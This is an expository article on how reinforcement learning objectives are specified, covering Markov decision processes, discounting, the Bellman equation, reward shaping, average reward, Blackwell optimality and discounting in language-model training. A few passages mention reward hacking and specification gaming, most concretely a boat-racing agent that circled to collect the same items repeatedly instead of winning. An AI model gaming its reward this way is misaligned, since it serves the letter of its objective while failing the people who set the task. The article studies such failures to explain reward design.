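# How Reinforcement Learning Defines What an Agent Should Pursue: Discounted Reward, Cost to a Goal, Constraints and Risk, Hidden States, and Learned Preferences

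## What does a reinforcement learning objective have to specify?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an *agent* (such as a robot or a game-playing program) learns to act on its *environment*, which is everything outside the agent that is relevant to the task. At each step the agent takes an *action*, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number, called a *reward* if higher is better or a *cost* if lower is better. Over many steps the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward or incur less cost. Prediction, the more familiar kind of machine learning, usually works from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions influence which data it will see next, and a good decision may require a short-term sacrifice, as Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*.

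A reinforcement learning *objective* is a choice of which numbers to use to evaluate an agent's behaviour and how to combine them. Researchers use several kinds of objective, and the best behaviour under one can be the opposite of the best behaviour under another in the same environment.

### A delivery with two routes

Suppose a robot at a depot must deliver a parcel, and each step costs 1. It can go by road or over a bridge. The road always takes 5 steps. The bridge takes 2 steps with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it is blocked and the trip takes 20. The robot picks its route at the depot, before it can know whether the bridge is blocked.

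The *expected value* of an uncertain quantity is its average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The road has an expected cost of 5, since nothing about it is uncertain. For the bridge the sum is

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 20 = 1.8 + 2 = 3.8.$$

On average, the bridge takes 1.2 fewer steps than the road. But no single bridge trip takes the average of 3.8 steps, and one in ten takes four times as long as the road.

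### The Markov decision process

A *state* describes the situation at a given step. In the delivery example, 26 states are enough: the depot, four points along the road, one point on the clear bridge, nineteen on the blocked route, and "delivered". The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for each state and action. The action "bridge" leads from the depot to "clear bridge, 1 step left" with probability 0.9 and to "blocked, 19 steps left" with probability 0.1. After that, the robot can only keep going.

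The states count the remaining steps so that the model has the *Markov property*, which means that once the present state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of the next state and reward. Suppose a designer instead merged all twenty points beyond the depot on the bridge route into a single state. A robot that has just entered that state will probably arrive at the next step, while a robot that has been in it for three steps has certainly met a blockage and has a long way to go. The history would then improve the prediction, so the property would fail. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that a raw sensor reading often lacks the property too, and recommends adding whatever is missing to the state, such as a velocity, a motor's temperature or the previous command.

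States, actions and rewards that obey this property make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple of six parts,

$$(S, A, T, I, R, \gamma).$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $I(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that transition; often its average over the next state, $R(s,a)$, is enough. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. Subramani and colleagues treat the first four parts of the tuple as the environment and the pair $(R, \gamma)$ as one of many ways to state an objective for it. A reward of this form, which depends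 only on the latest transition, is a *Markov reward*. It is popular largely because it permits the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state from the immediate reward and the values of the next states.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, from what it knows. In the delivery example a policy comes down to one number, the probability $q$ of taking the bridge. (Control engineers call a policy a feedback law and usually work with costs; Lee shows that nothing changes if one sets reward equal to negative cost and maximises where they would minimise.) Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and the probability of a particular trajectory is a product of the choices of the policy and the responses of the environment:

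$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = I(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The *return* is the total reward along one trajectory, $G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$. Every delivery ends, so the sum is finite even with $\gamma = 1$. The return is then minus the number of steps. Three trajectories are possible. The road has probability $1-q$ and return $-5$, the clear bridge has probability $0.9q$ and return $-2$, and the blocked bridge has probability $0.1q$ and return $-20$. The expected return is therefore $-5 + 1.2q$, which is highest at $q = 1$.

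### An objective ranks policies

The figure $-3.8$ matters only because it is higher than $-5$. Subramani and colleagues therefore define an objective by how it orders policies. For any two policies, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equally, and the ordering has no cycles. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make the same point using a distinction from linguistics. The reward numbers are syntax, and their meaning is a preference over ways of behaving, so two reward functions that yield the same preference have the same meaning.

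Doubling every step's cost leaves the ranking of routes unchanged, but adding 2 to the reward of every step up to delivery changes it, because each step then earns $+1$ instead of $-1$. The road now scores 5, the bridge scores 3.8, and the slowest trip is the best. For discounted rewards, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a result that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of three operations. The first multiplies the reward by a positive constant. The second moves reward among the possible next states without changing its average for any state and action. The third, *potential shaping*, assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for the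 starting state's term, which no policy can affect.

A weaker requirement is that an objective rank the right policy first. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, for any given policy, some reward function makes it optimal. One such function gives a reward of 0 for the actions the policy uses and $-1$ for all others. Producing a full ranking of policies is harder. In one small example in the same paper, reward functions could produce only six of twelve candidate orderings.

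The difference hardly matters if an agent finds the best policy, but training often fails to find it. Suppose the robot has a third route, a detour of 9 steps, and a faulty reward function assigns a cost of only half a unit to each of its steps. The bridge then costs 3.8, the detour 4.5 and the road 5, so the bridge is still correctly ranked first. But a learner that finds the bridge blocked on its first attempt may give up on it and choose the second-best route. With correct costs that would be the road, which takes 5 steps, but with the faulty costs it is the detour, which takes 9. Subramani and colleagues compare objectives by their rankings for essentially this reason. They argue that when finding the best policy is infeasible, a correct ranking is more likely to provide a useful training signal.

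Researchers have also compared reward functions that make the same policy optimal. For a small grid world, *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) randomly generated about 10 million reward functions, of which 5,000 made the intended policy optimal. It then ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm, for 10,000 steps on each of those 5,000 and counted the steps at which the learner preferred the intended action. Total reward would have been a misleading measure, because a reward function can give larger rewards without encouraging better behaviour.

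Even an objective that ranks policies correctly does not determine which policy training will produce. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) observes that potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies but often speeds up learning, so two reward functions that rank policies the same way can leave the agent with different policies after the same amount of training.

### The occupancy measure

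Much of the theory becomes simpler if one describes a policy by where it spends its time. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the expected number of times it visits each state-action pair, discounted where the objective is:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The expected return adds up, over all steps, the discounted reward for each pair times the probability of being there. Collecting the terms that belong to the same pair gives

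$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi)\, R(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

So expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, with the rewards as the coefficients. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the undiscounted form for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and this form also works for the delivery. A robot that takes the bridge with probability $q$ makes that choice $q$ times per trip on average, visits the clear-bridge state $0.9q$ times, and visits each of the nineteen blocked states $0.1q$ times. At a cost of 1 per visit, these add up to $q(1 + 0.9 + 1.9) = 3.8q$. Choosing the road at the depot and passing through the four road states adds $5(1-q)$, and the total matches the earlier calculation.

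Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits have to balance: what leaves a state must equal what enters it,

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = I(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} T(s \mid s',a')\, \mu(s',a').$$

*Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this flow constraint to test whether an occupancy measure is valid, and treats the measure itself as the solution. The corresponding policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = \mu(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \mu(s,a')$ in every state that it visits. For a finite MDP, the valid measures form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this to state reinforcement learning as a linear program. The corners of the polytope correspond to deterministic policies. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so it always reaches its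 maximum at some corner, and an agent that cares only about expected return never needs to randomise.

The geometry also gives a measure of how far two reward functions disagree. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treat each reward function as a direction, discard the part that no change of policy can affect, and measure the angle between what remains. The angle is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike. They then drew pairs of random reward functions for grid worlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped environments, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and trained on blends of the two. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked partway through optimisation of the blend and then fell. Training on a wrong reward can therefore help at first and do harm later, if that reward ranks the poor policies correctly but the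 good ones wrongly. The 19.3% doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice, because engineers don't choose reward functions at random.

Policies with the same occupancy measure can still produce quite different trajectories. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that under mild conditions any policy, even one that uses its whole memory of the episode, has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected return, as some policy that depends only on the current state. Their example has a single state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". One policy continues four times and then stops, so each of its episodes lasts 5 steps. The matching memoryless policy stops with probability 1/5 at every step, so its episodes also average 5 steps, but about 1.4% of them last 20 or more. Someone with a deadline would want an objective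 that distinguishes these two policies, which expected return does not do.

### Five choices

An objective therefore has to specify how to summarise chance outcomes, along with four other things. The designer must say what the agent adds up, which may be a reward, a cost, or several costs counted separately. The designer must also say what period the sum covers. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), distinguishes tasks of a fixed length, tasks that end when the agent enters a terminal state, and tasks that may go on forever. In the last kind, a plain sum could grow without bound, so the objective needs discounting or an average per step.

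The objective must also specify what the agent can observe, because a policy can use only what the agent knows. A robot that can see the state of the bridge from the depot has more policies to choose from than one that can't, and its best policy may be better. The last choice is where the numbers come from. A designer can write them by hand, as with the cost of 1 per step, or an algorithm can infer them from people's judgements of the agent's behaviour.

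Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including logical formulas that a trajectory either satisfies or violates. Five formulations cover many of the common cases. They can also be combined. For example, a robot might minimise a learned cost while staying within a limit and relying on a guess about a bridge it cannot see. The table shows each formulation on its own.

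| Formulation | What is added up | Over what period | How chance is summarised | What the agent observes | Who supplies the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | Reward, weighted by $\gamma^t$ | Usually no fixed end | Expected value | The state | The designer |
| Cost to a goal | Cost of each step | Until the agent reaches the goal | Expected value | The state | The designer |
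| Constraints and risk | Reward, often with separate costs | Any of the above | Expected value under limits, or a measure that stresses bad outcomes | The state, sometimes with a running total | The designer, who also sets the limit or the attitude to risk |
| Hidden states | Reward or cost | Any of the above | Expected value, which also averages over the possible states | Partial or noisy signals | The designer |
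| Learned preferences | A score fitted to people's choices | Often one whole trajectory | Usually expected value | Usually the state | People, through their comparisons |

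## What does an agent pursue when it maximises discounted reward?

Under the discounted objective, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

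The discount keeps this sum finite in tasks that never end. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, no value can be larger than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

To put the delivery in this form, let the robot collect a reward of 1 in the state "delivered", after which the process ends, and nothing anywhere else. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the road is worth $0.9^5 = 0.590$, and the bridge is worth

$$0.9 \times 0.9^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^{20} = 0.729 + 0.012 = 0.741.$$

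So the robot should take the bridge, as it should when it minimises the expected number of steps. However, blocked trips account for more than half of the bridge's 3.8 expected steps but less than 2% of its discounted value. If a blocked trip took 50 steps instead of 20, the bridge would average 6.8 steps, which is worse than the road, yet its discounted value would fall only to 0.730. At this discount factor, a reward 20 steps away is already worth so little that delaying it another 30 steps barely changes the bridge's discounted value.

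### The Bellman equation and its single solution

The value of a state splits into the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever comes next. For the best achievable value, $v^*$, this gives the Bellman equation

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v^*(s')\Big].$$

At the depot, the maximum is the larger of $0.9 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.590$ for the road and $0.9 \times (0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^{19}) \approx 0.741$ for the bridge, the same values as before.

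Since $v^*$ appears on both sides, it isn't obvious that the equation has exactly one solution. The proof treats the right-hand side as a procedure $B$ that takes any table of guesses $u$, with one number per state, and returns a new table $Bu$.

1. Take two tables $u$ and $w$, and let $d$ be the largest difference between them in any state.
2. For a given state and action, the reward is the same in both cases. The two bracketed expressions therefore differ by $\gamma$ times an average of differences between $u$ and $w$, which is at most $\gamma d$.
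3. If matching entries in two lists differ by at most $\gamma d$, so do the maxima of the lists. Hence $Bu$ and $Bw$ differ by at most $\gamma d$ in every state.
4. Each further round shrinks the difference by the same factor, so repeated application converges from any starting table, and the limit solves the equation. There cannot be two solutions, because $B$ would have to leave the distance between them unchanged and also shrink it.

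A procedure with this property is a *contraction*. The discount factor determines how fast the error shrinks. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 rounds are enough to cut the error to a tenth, while with $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 230.

A policy is optimal if, in each state, it chooses an action that attains the maximum. Its value satisfies the Bellman equation and therefore equals $v^*$. No other policy can do better, even if it uses the full history. At every step, the expected reward of its next action plus $\gamma$ times the expected $v^*$ of the next state is at most $v^*$ of the current state, because $v^*$ takes the maximum over actions. Applying this $n$ times bounds the policy's expected discounted reward over $n$ steps by $v^*(s_0)$, apart from a remainder that shrinks like $\gamma^n$. So a finite MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and ignores history. *Sharper Bounds on the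 Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to Lloyd Shapley's work on stochastic games.

The geometry of occupancy measures showed that some deterministic policy is optimal for a given start distribution. The Bellman equation also shows that a single policy is optimal from every state, provided the agent can choose its action separately in each state.

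### What the discount factor can stand for

One interpretation of $\gamma$ is time preference, meaning that the designer would rather have a reward sooner, as an investor would. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11% per step. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which engineers call the *effective horizon*. It is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for 0.99. The name is a little misleading because more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it in both cases.

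A constant $\gamma$ is a restrictive model of time preference. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) borrows an example in which someone offers either \$1 on day $t$ or \$1.10 on day $t+1$. An agent with a constant discount factor makes the same choice for every $t$. *Hyperbolic* discounting, which economists and psychologists use to describe people and animals, gives day $t$ a weight of $1/(1+t)$. On day 0, an agent that discounts this way prefers \$1 immediately to \$1.10 tomorrow (1 against 0.55), but it plans to wait the extra day if $t$ is 10 or more. If it restarts its clock when day 10 arrives, it will abandon that plan and take the \$1.

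An agent can carry out its original plan only if its policy depends on the time elapsed as well as the state. An earlier method for hyperbolic discounting left out elapsed time, and Moghimi and colleagues report better scores on Atari video games when the policy can vary with it. Hyperbolic discounting also breaks the contraction argument in tasks that never end, because the discount factor from one step to the next rises towards 1. They therefore follow the hyperbolic preferences up to a chosen horizon, then switch to a constant discount, and they bound the loss from this approximation.

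The discount factor can also be interpreted as the probability that the process continues at each step. If the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$ before each step, the agent receives a reward $t$ steps away with probability $\gamma^t$, so the robot's 0.741 is its chance of delivering the parcel.

Often, though, $\gamma$ has no meaning in the task and is there because algorithms work better with it. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the discount factor by which the designer will judge the agent, $\gamma_e$, from a lower one that the algorithm uses. They studied temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a state by repeatedly nudging it towards the observed reward plus $\gamma$ times the current estimate for the next state. Lowering $\gamma$ in this method produces exactly the same sequence of estimates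 as keeping $\gamma_e$ and adding a penalty

$$\lambda\, \hat v(s)^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma_e - \gamma}{2\gamma},$$

once one rescales the rewards and the step size. So a lower discount factor pulls value estimates towards zero, much as a statistician shrinks estimates from a small sample. In 1,000 random grid worlds with $\gamma_e = 0.99$, a lower discount factor gave markedly better estimates when data were scarce. An ordinary penalty on large parameters helped about as much, which supports the view that the discount was working as a statistical device here.

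### Shaping: changing the rewards without changing the goal

A reward that arrives only at the end is hard to learn from, and designers often add intermediate rewards. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that potential shaping does this safely. With $\Phi(s)$ as the potential of state $s$, the new reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero once the process has ended, the value of every policy in state $s$ drops by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so every ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

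The choice of potential can greatly affect learning. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot knew $v^*$ and used it as the potential. Choosing the road at the depot would then yield an immediate reward of $0.590 - 0.741 = -0.151$. Choosing the bridge would yield $+0.069$ if it is clear and $-0.620$ if it is blocked, which averages to zero. The robot would learn the value of its choice after one step instead of at the end of the trip. In practice nobody knows $v^*$ beforehand, so a designer has to use a rough guess such as the remaining distance.

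"Shaping" now refers to much more than this formula. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of how researchers train large language models by reinforcement learning, lists added rewards for length, format, style and grammar. The 1999 guarantee covers such bonuses only if they have the form above. The survey also describes a boat-racing game in which an agent earned rewards for collecting items as well as for winning, and learned to circle a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly. Potential-based rewards rule this out because an agent that returns to state $s$ after $n$ steps earns $\gamma^n\Phi(s) - \Phi(s)$ in added reward, which is negative for any positive potential.

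### Does the discount factor belong to the goal or to the algorithm?

Changing $\gamma$ can change what the agent should do, even if $\gamma$ is meant only as a computational aid. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. An agent goes round loops forever and has a choice in only one state, where going left gives a reward of 1 on the first step and going right gives a reward of 2 on the fifth. If both loops take five steps, the agent should go right when $2\gamma^4 > 1$, or $\gamma > 0.5^{1/4} \approx 0.841$. An algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the discounted value of each action and picks the highest, will therefore settle on the left loop at $\gamma = 0.8$ and the right loop at $\gamma = 0.9$.

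Their preferred objective for tasks without an end is the *average reward* per step,

$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The left loop earns 0.2 per step and the right loop 0.4, whatever the discount factor. The loops are equally long, but if the left loop took only two steps, it would earn 0.5 per step, more than the right loop. A robot that starts a new delivery at the depot as soon as it finishes the last one would complete $1/3.8 = 0.263$ deliveries per step by the bridge and 0.2 by the road.

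Their main argument concerns agents that cannot represent every policy. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if its value is at least as high as any other policy's in *every* state. The Bellman equation guarantees that such a policy exists, but only if the agent can choose freely in each state. Real environments have too many states for that, so engineers use a neural network or some other compact function, which usually cannot represent the policy that is best in every state.

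A small invented example shows what goes wrong. A machine alternates between two states, day and night, regardless of its actions. Action $x$ earns a reward of 1 by day and 0 by night, and action $y$ earns 0 by day and 1.05 by night. The machine's policy has a single parameter, the probability of choosing $x$, which is the same day and night. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two extreme policies, always $x$ and always $y$, compare as follows.

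| Policy | Value by day | Value by night | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $x$ | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.500 |
| Always $y$ | 4.97 | 5.53 | 0.525 |

Neither policy is better in both states. Mixing them does not help, since any increase in the probability of $x$ raises the value by day and lowers it by night. The state-by-state criterion is a *partial order*, which can leave some pairs of policies unranked, and in this class it ranks no pair. Naik and colleagues conclude that the "best representable policy" is undefined, and that discounted reinforcement learning in continuing tasks is therefore not an optimisation problem.

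The expected return $J(\pi) = \sum_s I(s)\, v_\pi(s)$ gives every policy a single number by weighting the value of each state by the probability $I(s)$ of starting there. If the machine always starts by day, $x$ has the higher expected return, 5.26 against 4.97.

Naik and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that it gives undue importance to the beginning of a life that never ends. The agent may never see its start states again, so there is little reason to judge it by the rewards it collects soon after leaving them. In the example, the machine would go on choosing $x$ for ever and earn 0.5 per step instead of 0.525, merely because it was switched on in the morning. They consider two better choices. One is to weight each state by $d_\pi(s)$, the fraction of time the policy spends in it, and the other is to let $\gamma$ approach 1. Both lead back to average reward. For the first, the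 identity is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v_\pi(s) = \bar r(\pi),$$

and the table bears it out: for $x$, one tenth of the mean of 5.26 and 4.74 is 0.5. With this weighting $\gamma$ drops out of the goal altogether.

Their answer is convincing for tasks that never end, such as cooling a data centre. It is much weaker for delivering a parcel or answering a question put to a language model, because each attempt has a real beginning and the start distribution determines which attempts matter. Even for continuing tasks, the paper's title overstates the objection, which is that fixing a start distribution may yield the wrong optimisation problem, not that it yields none.

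Average reward also has difficulties. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that its Bellman procedure is not a contraction and may have several solutions, and that a tiny change in a policy can change its average reward abruptly. They also define average reward separately for each starting state. These averages can differ if an agent can get stuck in different regions of its environment, and policies are then again only partially ordered. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, also argue against discounting in continuing tasks, but note that learning algorithms for average reward typically need an environment in which every state can be reached from every other.

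### How close to 1 is close enough?

Events that happen only once also have no effect on average reward, so a robot with a single parcel earns an average of zero by either route. *Blackwell optimality*, named after the statistician David Blackwell, is a stricter criterion that requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward, but a policy can have the highest average reward without being Blackwell-optimal, as the single parcel shows.

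A finite MDP always has a Blackwell-optimal policy, and Grand-Clément and Petrik explain why. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a system of linear equations, so the value of each state is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every $\gamma$ or zero at only finitely many points. Because there are finitely many states and deterministic policies, the ranking of policies in each state stops changing beyond some $\gamma$ below 1. A policy that is optimal beyond that point stays optimal as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

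The *Blackwell threshold* is the smallest number above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In the two-loop example it is 0.841. In the delivery example it is 0, because taking the bridge is optimal at every discount factor. With a 50-step blockage, the threshold would be about 0.977. The robot would take the bridge below that value and the road above it, since the road has the lower expected number of steps.

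The 2019 paper *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* considers a family of problems in which an agent can stay near a small reward $r_d$ or travel $D$ steps to a larger one, $R_{\max}$. The agent prefers to travel only if its discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds the critical value $(r_d/R_{\max})^{1/D}$. If the small reward is worth half as much as the larger one, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ will stay near the small reward whenever the larger one is 69 or more steps away.

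In general the threshold can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues published new bounds in October 2026 for problems with $n$ states, whole-number rewards no larger than $W$ in size, and transition probabilities that are multiples of $1/M$. They state them for the interest rate $\rho = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which approaches 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Any rate below

$$\frac{1}{4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor}}$$

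is safe in every such problem. They also construct problems in which the rate must fall to $1/\big((2W-1)M^{n-1}\big)$ or lower.

The hard cases are those where the agent must accept losses now for a small chance of lasting reward. In a version with three states, $W = 1$ and $M = 10$, the agent can do nothing or repeatedly take a reward of $-1$ for a chance to advance. Each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Trying is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.9902. Each further state in the chain cuts the chance by a factor of ten, so with a fourth state the threshold rises to about 0.999.

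Both bounds contain the factor $M^{n-1}$, so no better proof can remove the exponential growth. Without randomness, a wide gap remains between the best guarantee and the hardest known examples. But these are worst cases. For the delivery, which has 27 states including the end of the process, the general bound requires an interest rate below roughly $10^{-34}$, although any discount factor would work. The practical difficulty, as Naik and colleagues stress, is that the threshold depends on an environment the agent doesn't yet know, and that most algorithms become less stable as $\gamma$ rises.

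### Discounts that vary from state to state

So far $\gamma$ has been the same everywhere. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) argues that a rational designer need not accept that. In the central example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. It can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. The designer assigns utility 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to staying on the middle path and 50 to staying on the high path, and also assigns utilities to routes on which the agent jumps down earlier or later.

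No single discount factor fits all these numbers. The utility of walking one more step on a path before jumping determines the reward for that step, and with a constant $\gamma$, that reward determines the utility of staying on the path forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the implied utilities are $-30$ for the high path and $-20$ for the middle one, which puts them in the wrong order. Pitis proves that this happens for every $\gamma$ below 1.

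The alternative, derived from seven axioms of rational choice, is a Bellman equation with a discount for each state and action:

$$U(s, a, \pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[U(s', \pi)\big].$$

$U(s,a,\pi)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$. The factor $\Gamma$ may sometimes exceed 1, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. Earlier economists had ruled this out, arguing that repeating an action with $\Gamma$ above 1 for ever would produce unbounded utility. Pitis replies that many of these repetitions are impossible, and that a chess agent does not need to evaluate a game in which it plays the same opening move for ever.

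A constant discount factor can still produce the right optimal policy. If $U^*$ is the utility under the best policy, the reward $R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$ makes that policy optimal for any $\gamma$ below 1. The error is in how the other policies are ranked, as in the cliff example. So the argument for variable discounts matters most when training stops short of the optimum, as it usually does in large problems.

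More recent work varies the discount to help the algorithm learn. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that $\gamma$ is part of the problem when the objective is discounted, but is a trade-off between bias and variance when the designer cares about the undiscounted total. The best trade-off may differ between states, so the method trains a small network to choose a discount between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state. A naive version fails because the network can reduce its prediction error by giving less weight to the uncertain future. *AdaGamma* therefore fits the discount to rewards observed over several steps, using a reference discount that the network cannot alter directly.

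Varying the discount raised a standard algorithm's average score on a simulated walking humanoid from 5,371 to 6,908. The method also did significantly better than a fixed discount in a four-week live test on a logistics company's recommender system. The contraction proof still holds for any fixed table of discounts whose maximum is below 1. The experiments show that a variable discount can help learning, but they don't establish whether anyone's preferences have that form.

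### Discounting in the training of language models

Most current training of language models uses no discount. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* finds that nearly all frameworks set $\gamma = 1$ and that researchers rarely try other values. The survey covers published methods, so it doesn't show what the largest companies do internally. In the standard set-up, each action adds one *token*, a word or part of a word, and the only reward comes at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer. Responses have a maximum length, so the return is finite without discounting, and with $\gamma = 1$ it equals the final reward.

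Even a mild discount per token would change this considerably. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct answer of 500 tokens would be worth about 0.61 and one of 2,000 tokens about 0.14. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) objects to starting with a lower $\gamma$ and raising it during training, because the discount suppresses the signal that training depends on. The analysis in *TPPO* (2026) also points to an advantage of $\gamma = 1$. Without discounting, the value of a partial answer is the probability that it will end up correct, and each token's credit is the change it makes in that probability.

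The case for discounting is that shorter correct answers are cheaper. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, write $p$ for the probability of success and $L$ for the average length of a successful attempt, and show that for $\gamma$ near 1

$$J_\gamma(\pi) \approx p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big).$$

Accuracy is the leading term, so a Blackwell-optimal policy provably maximises accuracy first and minimises length only among equally accurate policies. This holds even within a restricted class of policies, provided the class is finite. The partial-order objection does not arise, because results are averaged over a given distribution of questions.

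In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues discounted the reward for correctness based only on the number of reasoning tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average response from the model Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct fell from 218 tokens to 170, with accuracy unchanged at 91.1%. On the harder AIME 2025 competition problems, Phi-4's responses became more than a third shorter while accuracy rose from 14.0% to 19.3%, though on another set, OLYMPIAD, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. Because the researchers chose each discount factor $\gamma$ so that accuracy in training did not fall, the results show that a suitable value can be found by trial, but not that every value near 1 is safe. In a further test, stronger discounting reduced accuracy.

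The effect of a discount factor also depends on what counts as a step. *GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments for language-model agents, distinguishes three conventions, in which an action is a token, a whole response, or an entire interaction of many turns. Under the third, every episode has length 1, so $\gamma$ is effectively 1 and the agent loses the incentive to finish quickly. Many researchers apply GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, to interactions of many turns in this way.

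The experiment in *GEM* treated each response as an action and asked a small model to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50, with feedback on whether the number was higher or lower. Smaller discount factors led to fewer turns, and training converged on binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess and needs at most six guesses. A discount of 0.99 per turn would be about 0.99998 per token if each turn had 500 tokens, so the same $\gamma$ can make an agent mildly impatient when applied per turn but give it an overwhelming preference for short answers when applied per token.

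## How does reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost differ?

A delivery ends when the parcel arrives, so its costs can add up to a finite total without a discount. The *stochastic shortest path* problem, or SSP, is an MDP with a goal state $g$ that the agent never leaves once it has arrived, and where it pays nothing more. Before that it pays $c(s,a)$ for each action, and the objective is to minimise the expected total

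$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

where $T$ is the random time of arrival. With a cost of 1 per step this is the expected arrival time, 5 by the road and 3.8 by the bridge. Nobody fixes the length of an episode in advance. It depends on the policy, and under a bad policy it may be infinite. (The agent must also be able to tell that it has arrived. If it can't, it needs the beliefs of a later section.)

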